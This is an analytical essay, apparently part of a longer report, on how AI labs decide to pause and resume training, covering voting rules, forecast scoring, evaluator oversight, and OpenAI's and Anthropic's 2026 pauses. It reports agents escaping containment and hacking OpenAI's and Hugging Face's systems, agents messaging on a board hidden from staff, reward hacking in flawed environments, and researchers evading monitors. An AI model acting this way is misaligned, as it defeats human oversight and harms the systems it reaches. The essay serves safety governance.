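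The pauses of 2026 show that AI laboratories can stop a run, at least briefly. They are weaker evidence about escalation of commitment, because Anthropic and OpenAI expected to resume and never had to write off a model. An executive who readily agrees to a six-week pause might still resist extending it if the safeguards are not ready.

People who forecast danger can cling to their beliefs too. Someone who has warned for years that the next model will be uncontrollable has a reputation at stake, and may explain away a reassuring test as easily as an optimist explains away an alarm. In the running example, a clear result is 4.5 times as likely if the safeguards will hold as if they will fail, which is just enough to persuade the pessimist to continue. If the pessimist treats it as only four times as likely, the estimated risk stays at about 9.7%, and the vote is still to stop. Doubting the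 test may be reasonable when models can detect a test, but a pessimist who raises this objection only after a clear result is making the same mistake as the executives who kept the valve.

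## Who should decide, and who should check

Optimists and pessimists can both explain away a test result they dislike, so more evidence won't always settle an argument among a laboratory's leaders. Before a training run starts, the leaders need to agree on how they will decide if they disagree, and on who will check the decision.

### Voting rules for a divided leadership

Suppose five leaders put the risk in the running example at 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 30%. The break-even probability is 9.1%, so three of them want to continue and two want to stop.

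Letting one executive decide alone is fast and makes it clear who is responsible, but the outcome depends on which of the five it is. Under majority rule, training continues, and the leader with the middle forecast, 8%, effectively decides. If continuing requires unanimity, or if any member can veto training, the most worried leader decides, much as under maxmin, and training stops.

A majority vote doesn't account for how worried each leader is. The five estimates average 12%, at which continuing is worth −32, yet the majority votes to continue.

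The rule should also cover ties. If one of the three supporters is away, the vote is two to two. Training then continues if a majority is required to stop it, but stops if a majority is required to continue.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain that when any member of a group can act alone, the group will act more often than it should, even if everyone wants only the common good. Whoever most overestimates the benefits will go ahead whatever the others think. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think publishing this is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where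 the winning bidder may have paid too much.

Suppose each of the five leaders has a 10% chance of misjudging whether a run should go ahead, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can start the run alone, a bad run goes ahead with probability

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

Under majority rule, at least three of them have to be wrong:

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.9\%$$

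| Who must agree before training continues | Chance that a bad run continues | Chance that a good run stops |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| One named executive | 10% | 10% |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of the five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

The unilateralist's curse applies to stopping a training run as well as to starting one. In this example, a laboratory where any one person can stop a run will pause needlessly as often as a laboratory where any one person can start a run will start recklessly.

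These figures depend heavily on the leaders making errors independently, which is unrealistic for people who read the same test reports. Suppose that in half of all decisions the leaders rely on the same evidence and are either all right or all wrong. A majority then lets about 5.4% of bad runs continue, and a veto for every member lets 5.0% continue. But the veto still stops about 25% of good runs, compared with 5.4% for the majority. If the leaders always share their errors, the error rate is 10% under every rule. To keep some independence, leaders can share all their evidence but write down their own conclusions before hearing anyone else's.

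Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone. They consider several ways to follow it, including group deliberation and deferring to an authority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the principle, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection has some force inside a laboratory, where one employee may be the only person to have noticed a problem. But it is a better argument for letting that employee halt a run than for letting an enthusiast start one, because a laboratory can usually resume a run it halted by mistake.

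Voting inside each company doesn't remove the curse between companies. If five companies each used majority rule, with the error rates above and independent errors, there would still be about a 4% chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead.

### When a bias towards stopping is worth its cost

Majority rule is the best of the five rules for both the optimist and the pessimist in the running example. It is worth about 97 to the optimist and 67 to the pessimist, compared with 58 and 41 for a veto. A larger possible loss can change this.

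A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time changes the odds by a factor of nine. In a three-to-two vote to continue, all but one of the votes cancel out, so a pessimist who started at 30% should come down to about 4.5%, which is below the break-even probability, and accept the result. If the loss is 10,000, the break-even probability is about 1%, so a three-to-two vote isn't enough, but a four-to-one vote is, because it lowers the pessimist's estimate to about 0.06%. At that loss, requiring four votes is worth about 63 to the pessimist, compared with 44 for a simple majority. Requiring all five would be worthwhile only if the loss exceeded about 170,000.

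The case for a veto is stronger when people miss dangers more often than they imagine them. Suppose each of five leaders independently overlooks 40% of bad runs but wrongly objects to only 2% of good ones. A majority vote would let about 32% of bad runs continue. Giving each leader a veto would let about 1% of bad runs continue and stop about 10% of good ones.

| | Value to the optimist (2%) | Value to the pessimist (30%) |
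|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 92 | −25 |
| Veto for every member | 88 | 60 |

The pessimist gains a lot from a veto that takes little from the optimist, so leaders debating one should look at how often past objections were false alarms.

A temporary veto would lose less of the gain from good runs. Any member could halt the run long enough for a test, and a majority would then decide whether to resume. With 10% error rates, someone would still halt 41% of good runs, but each needless pause would lose 10 rather than the whole gain of 100. The average loss per good run would be about 4 instead of 41.

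### Scoring the leaders' forecasts

Leaders will take more care over their forecasts if someone checks them later. Before each run, every leader can write down probabilities for events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as the model exceeding the 45-hour hacking threshold at its first quarterly test. Someone with no stake in the run can keep the forecasts and calculate a Brier score for each leader.

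Suppose one leader says 20%, another says 80%, and the model exceeds the threshold. Their scores are

$$(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64 \qquad (1 - 0.8)^2 = 0.04$$

Lower is better, so the second leader did far better. If the model had stayed below the threshold, they would have swapped scores.

Leaders can't expect to improve their Brier scores, where lower is better, by misstating their beliefs. A leader who believes the probability is 20% and says so expects a score of 0.16. Saying 0% to win the argument would raise the expected score to 0.20, and saying 50% to seem moderate would raise it to 0.25.

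The main difficulty in comparing leaders' forecasting records is that a laboratory finishes few large runs. Suppose events happen 80% of the time, and one leader always predicts 80% while another always predicts 60%. The worse forecaster still has the better score 26% of the time after five independent events, and about 9% of the time after 20. A laboratory can ask many questions about each run, but the answers tend to be correlated. If a model is stronger than expected, it will probably beat expectations on hacking, biology and AI research at once, so 20 questions about one run provide much less information than 20 independent events.

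Scores are even less useful for judging forecasts of rare disasters. Even if the pessimist's estimate of 30% is right, a run will end without the bad case 70% of the time, and the optimist will then score better. If the leaders stop the run, nobody learns who was right. So the laboratory should mostly score forecasts of results it will get whether or not the run continues, such as tests on an existing checkpoint or a smaller model.

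### Who can stop a run at OpenAI and Anthropic

At both companies, executives make the first decision and directors can overrule them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff advises on whether the safeguards are adequate. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

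That committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, under terms agreed when Delaware's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The terms mention halting releases but not training runs, so the committee may have to work through the full board to stop a run that executives want to continue.

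At Anthropic, the decision to stop training rests mostly with the company's leaders. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the risk report only in special cases. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company designed the trust to eventually choose most of the board. This gives the trust influence over who runs the company, but choosing directors is a slow way to stop a training run that may do harm within days.

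Anthropic also checks its own work. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a review done before staff start using a new model. The report also includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. Claude may find mistakes in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence that Claude itself can be trusted.

Directors and trustees mostly learn about a model from the executives they oversee. Executives who have persuaded themselves that containment will hold may pass that confidence on to the board. Experiments on failing projects support giving the decision to someone new, but that person also needs evidence from outside the project team.

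### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators used to test models mainly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Altman made a similar promise that month.

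Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun this work. Six METR employees use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can make them remove some sensitive information.

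A month later, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest assessment whose length has been published. The nonprofit Transluce set out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the plans for METR and for Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

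| Evaluator | Company and scale | What it examines | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, six staff | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, six staff for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone could tell | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI, six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
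| METR | OpenAI, two planned assessments | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run, then its monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | It writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's program gives evaluators less access than Altman promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they can see anything more. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that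 none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Under the announced terms, evaluators can advise but cannot stop a training run, like the data monitoring committees of drug trials. But Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes to it directly, so directors who can challenge the executives will see even the evidence that OpenAI keeps from the public.

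Evaluators with no formal power may also change what a company does. In October, METR reported that two researchers had spent three weeks trying to get around OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They found several ways to do so, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI might have done this anyway, but METR's report made the gap public.

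### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A blogger's commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic also disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because its safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version,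 they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An executive deciding about the next run should not take much comfort from this, because if today's models are safe mainly because they can't do much, their safety is weak evidence that a more capable successor would be safe. An optimist could accurately report that METR considers the risk low, while a pessimist could cite the same review as a reason to pause.

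The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR's staff moved into the company. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing.

METR had been critical before. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't establish that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence from elsewhere.

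METR had much more access for its November work on the same risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepts that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) separately estimates how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers can see METR's conclusion but have to trust its judgment for much of the reasoning.

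### Pressure, access and responsibility

The most obvious objection to relying on either executives or evaluators is that both face commercial pressure. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so a long pause could now hurt thousands of outside shareholders as well as its staff. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply to a critic who made a similar complaint. The reply lists choices that cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards and support for state regulation when it was politically risky. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations sometimes left Anthropic little choice. These choices are stronger evidence that the company will give up some revenue for safety than that it would abandon a nearly finished model.

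Payment can compromise evaluators too. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

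An evaluator that takes no money from a company still depends on it for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses the social ties. Its critical reviews partly answer Gyges, because they show that it will publish findings Anthropic might not like. But Gyges is right that METR's authority is weaker than that of government bank supervisors, whom a bank can't dismiss. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which could make their access harder to withdraw.

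Even a permanent and well-funded evaluator would lack an agreed standard to check against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. AI evaluators therefore have to use judgment, whereas accountants can compare a company's books with accepted rules. For this reason, Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can examine it. Redactions as extensive as those in METR's November assessment make such outside review difficult.

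More checks can also make each person feel less responsible. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 10% of dangerous models. If three reviewers rely on each other and each miss half, together they will miss 12.5%, even if their errors are independent. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic accepts that it remains responsible for its models' safety. A laboratory could make this responsibility concrete by requiring the executive who approves a run to sign the decision and record their own estimate of the risk, along with any evaluators' objections they overruled.

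## Carrying out a pause and deciding when to resume

An executive who orders a pause in training must also decide what will stop, what staff will do in the meantime, and what must happen before work resumes. OpenAI and Anthropic each faced these decisions twice in the second half of 2026.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | An incident, then a measured capability | RL on models meant for release, and Astra work that missed new security rules | Two weeks for the RL, longer for other work | Stronger security and more evidence of alignment |
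| Anthropic, August | Incidents | High-risk RL and cybersecurity tests on unreleased models | Several weeks for the RL | Real-time monitoring and stronger containment |
| OpenAI, September | An incident | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | Validated fixes and more attacks on its own defenses |
| Anthropic, November–January | A judgement made in advance | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety |

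### What made the laboratories stop

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with some of their safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got out of the test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. On July 20, after discovering the breach of its own systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on.

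A test result caused the second stage of the pause. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. This is the only one of the four cases in which work stopped because of a measured capability, under a rule written in advance.

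OpenAI also acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. Further tests convinced it, as it explains in *Path to Astra*. Stopping training to prevent harm doesn't require proof, just as stopping a drug trial for that reason doesn't.

Incidents also triggered the next two pauses. Anthropic reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another on August 4. On September 20, one of OpenAI's research models reached the internet from a training environment that should have been sealed.

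Anthropic's delay of pretraining is the exception. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei says the company decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. That judgement combines a forecast of what the next model will be able to do with an assessment of the safeguards Anthropic had then. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, but Anthropic decided on it after a summer with many incidents.

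A capability forecast alone did not cause any of the four pauses. OpenAI said that rapid research progress had made its safety work more urgent, but it paused only after an attack and a test result. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a leader worried about a forecast should turn it into a standard that the laboratory can fail to meet, as Anthropic did.

### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

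OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) gives the fullest account of the company's first pause. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

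OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold on August 18, while staff used smaller runs to study the models' behavior and test the safeguards. Many Astra jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments, starting with the safety and alignment jobs. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), which describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety concerns.

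Some Astra training continued because it already met the new requirements. This is consistent with the Preparedness Framework if the requirements were adequate, but OpenAI itself decided that they were. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra within a month of the August 7 announcement.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI expanded its monitoring during the pause. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning it wrote. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show that the alert is false within another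 30 minutes.

Under this rule, the activity stops unless the people on duty can establish that the alert is false, which reverses the usual default of continuing. They don't have to agree about how dangerous the model is or what it will be able to do next year.

But the rule works only if a person or an automatic system stops the run. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, while OpenAI's own account leaves it to the teams. The difference mattered in the September incident. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown that should have followed failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, about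 two hours longer than the 30-minute rule allows. In the Rennes drug trial, staff similarly gave the next dose after a volunteer had fallen ill.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI has since published guidelines under which a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. As described, the guideline would not have stopped the September run, because someone did acknowledge the alert. A safer rule would pause the run unless someone resolves the alert.

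A newer measure comes closer to fixing the problem. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for each stage from training to release. Research now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide whether to give the order. An automatic stop failed in September, so OpenAI would need regular unannounced drills to show that the new one is reliable.

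### What a pause costs in practice

OpenAI says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not given a total. Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes engineers' time and the value of the delayed research, which could be much larger.

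The new monitoring may eventually use up more computing time than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches, though the figure varies a lot between types of work. If the supply of chips is fixed, that leaves about 83% of computing for the activity, and monitoring uses up two weeks' worth every 12 weeks. A laboratory that weighs pausing against continuing should therefore include the computing needed for the safeguards it will have to run after it resumes.

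Investors don't seem to have considered Anthropic's delay a serious loss. The company's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, the day Amodei announced it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The stock had been trading for less than two weeks and other news may have moved it, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay. But it counts against the idea that a short pause will always lower a laboratory's share price.

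### Where the computing goes

A partial pause can set research back less than it appears to because researchers find other uses for the chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, measured this reallocation in the company's RL work. In the week after August 7, when Astra became subject to stricter security, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline.

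We can use these figures to work out how large Astra's share was. If A is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and O is the allocation to all others, then

$$0.172\,O \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A, \quad\text{so}\quad O \approx 2.9A$$

Astra-class models accounted for about a quarter of the computing in these workloads before the restrictions and about a tenth afterwards. Total computing fell by only about 2%.

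The broader stop in July affected every model that used the service, so RL computing fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new restrictions. At least in these two cases, the broad stop reduced total training, while the restriction on one class of models mostly moved it elsewhere.

The August figures cover only one week and one kind of training. They also don't show how much capability research OpenAI gave up, because most of the Astra-class computing between July 20 and August 6 had gone to testing safety and security improvements. Some of the 59.2% decline may therefore have been in safety work.

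OpenAI concludes that computing "remains valuable and flexible" under new controls, and that debates about the pace of AI should cover how companies use the computing they free up. Using it for other work can make a pause easier to agree on. Suppose idle chips account for 8 of the 10 lost to delay in the running example, and other work recovers 85% of that 8. The loss falls to 3.2. Pausing to test is then worth 81 to the optimist, who would get only 78 from continuing, and −0.2 to the pessimist, who would get 0 from stopping. The optimist now prefers the pause, and the pessimist only slightly prefers stopping. In reality, the other work would probably be worth less than the work it replaced, or researchers would have chosen it first.

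The same flexibility makes a partial pause less useful for slowing AI progress. Researchers who can't train Astra can develop better methods on other models and apply them to Astra later. Whether this matters depends on why the laboratory paused. If leaders fear what one model might do during training, moving the chips to weaker models removes most of that danger. If they want safety research to catch up with capabilities, they also have to control how researchers use the chips during the pause. In Gan's model, for example, risk fell most under a long pause that also moved computing from capability research to safety.

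Anthropic's delay of pretraining raises the same question. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another commenter replies that an insider would probably expose such a deception after such a public statement. RogerDearnaley points to other sacrifices, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety. These are reasons to think the delay is sincere, but they don't show how much it slows Anthropic down. The company could help answer that by publishing how it used its computing power, as OpenAI did.

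### What Anthropic did with the time

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes what the company did while it paused its higher-risk RL and its cybersecurity tests. Engineers built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic then adapted the classifier for RL so that training would not encourage models to evade it.

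Anthropic also moved its high-risk tests to stronger containment and reviewed records of recent tests. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own containment to reach off-limits outside systems, but it found several configuration mistakes that models had used.

Anthropic suspects that one reason models try to escape containment is flawed training environments, in which a model can earn a high score by cheating, or can succeed only by cheating. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations of incidents like those of the summer, the model tended to break out of its environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

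The experiment supports using a pause to repair both training environments and containment. It doesn't show how much the remaining flaws affect Anthropic's ordinary models, which train on a mixture with far fewer bad environments. Anthropic says cheating in training is not the only cause of its incidents.

Anthropic had already interrupted its work for this reason twice in 2026. In February, it saw signs of cheating during an RL run, returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed. The halt caused little disruption because staff noticed the problem early and had a recent checkpoint. In April, new environments were arriving faster than reviewers could check them, so the company froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty and restored those only after repairing them.

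But the April work had gaps. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which let flawed environments stay in training. A parallel effort to strengthen security overlooked the tests that outside partners ran, and the incidents Anthropic reported on July 30 happened in such a test. A pause gives staff time to fix the problems they are looking for, but they can easily miss others.

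### Agreeing on when to resume

Leaders who agree to stop may still disagree about when to restart. Suppose the test in the running example raises an alarm, so both the optimist and the pessimist want to stop. The optimist now estimates the risk at about 14%, and the pessimist at about 77%. Engineers repair the safeguards, and the leaders decide not to lower their estimates until new tests provide evidence that the repairs work.

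One clear result would lower the optimist's estimate to about 3.5%, below the break-even probability of 9.1%. The pessimist's estimate would still be about 43%, and it would take three independent clear results in total to bring it below 9.1%. If the leaders don't agree before the pause on a condition for resuming, the optimist may see the second and third tests as obstruction, and the pessimist may see a restart after one test as reckless.

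A good restart condition would therefore state the test, the passing result, who will judge the result, and what happens if the model fails. None of the four pauses had a public condition this specific.

### Whether outsiders could check the conditions

OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their first pauses only after much of the work had resumed. OpenAI described its two-week RL pause on August 18, after it had ended. Anthropic announced its RL pause on August 31, when most of that training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still paused pending manual review, and others pending an improved classifier.

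Anthropic argued in August that it didn't need a pause, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). Its RL pause had probably already begun by then, since it lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of that month. Outsiders evidently can't tell whether a laboratory has paused unless the laboratory tells them.

Evidence on whether these restart conditions were adequate is mixed. 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026) reports that on September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search of 141,000 test records had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. It had therefore resumed most of its RL before it knew how many incidents there had been. An undiscovered incident might have involved a weakness that the new safeguards didn't cover, though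 not every restart has to wait for a full count.

OpenAI was more open about its conditions in September. While the pause was still in effect, it said that work would resume once it had validated its fixes and finished more adversarial testing. It also said that it would not resume training the model involved, but would start a fresh run with better alignment methods. That decision gave up work that a checkpoint could have preserved, so it is better evidence of restraint than a delay alone.

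OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It announced this on October 23, so for three weeks the public could not know that the pause had ended. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents attack its training environments, and that it says it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The agents also found a flaw in a widely used data compression tool, and the tool's maintainers have since corrected it. This shows that the exercise was serious, but most of the public evidence that OpenAI met its conditions still comes from OpenAI.

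OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had fixed all the weaknesses they had found in its production monitoring safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026) reports that frontier training will continue without internet access until OpenAI believes its safeguards are good enough. BNN Bloomberg's account of the restart doesn't separately mention the large RL run that OpenAI put on hold in August. In November, METR announced plans for its work at OpenAI that include studying misbehavior in the company's largest RL run. This suggests that such a run has gone ahead, though it may not be the same one.

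Anthropic's delay of pretraining was still in effect in early December. Amodei says the company will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January, but the public can't check that condition because it depends on Anthropic's own judgment. METR's staff might be able to, because they have worked inside the company since October. Of the four pauses, only this one had embedded evaluators in place before it began.

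### A standing condition for future runs

On September 28, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* a more permanent restart condition, under which a laboratory would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The long-term goal is a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable.

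The documentation for a training run covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. A member of another team then writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the safety argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must begin a plan for pausing every affected run.

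If any one of three reviewers could veto a run, and each independently vetoed 10% of good runs by mistake, together they would stop about 27% of good runs. Another veto adds little protection when reviewers rely on the same evidence. The dissent report may help more, because it gives them an argument that the training team didn't write.

OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines internally when it published them, so the October restart probably did not fully test them. The guidelines also leave the final decision to the company's own executives. The public would learn the conclusions of investigations into serious incidents only after they ended.

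### Whether the pauses were too short or too narrow

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the first two pauses were a good start. But he wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions", and thinks the companies still lack serious controls to prevent incidents. Mills and Sabin observe that both companies have adopted the milder word "pacing" and that neither is stopping.

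The September incident is good evidence that OpenAI's first pause didn't achieve enough. About a month after OpenAI described its stronger safeguards, a model reached the internet again. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections that its systems needed, and its red-team agents later found weaknesses in almost all of them. A longer pause in the summer might have given OpenAI time to find these weaknesses before the incident. But OpenAI had already attacked its own environments during that pause, so more time might not have helped without better testing.

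The safeguards improved detection. Before the Hugging Face attack, agents had exchanged messages for months on a board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about, according to Forlini. In September, an alert came within 15 minutes. OpenAI's first pause seems to have made escapes easier to notice without reliably preventing them, which helps only if staff can stop a run quickly.

The companies mostly defend the pauses as time to install particular safeguards. Anthropic told Mills and Sabin that it needed the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its containment. By that standard, a pause should last until the safeguards work. This is reasonable for preventing another escape, but critics such as Lifland want enough time for alignment research or an international agreement. Anthropic says it has slowed down its own work, but that slowing the whole field requires coordination between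 governments and industry. Pachocki told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating this kind of pacing across laboratories and countries.

Critics also object that the companies waited for something to go wrong. Roon, a popular pseudonymous commentator on AI, welcomed the summer's pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Anthropic's delay of pretraining was proactive, and Amodei says the company would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can better judge the delay if Anthropic announces the restart when it happens and publishes the evidence that persuaded it to resume.
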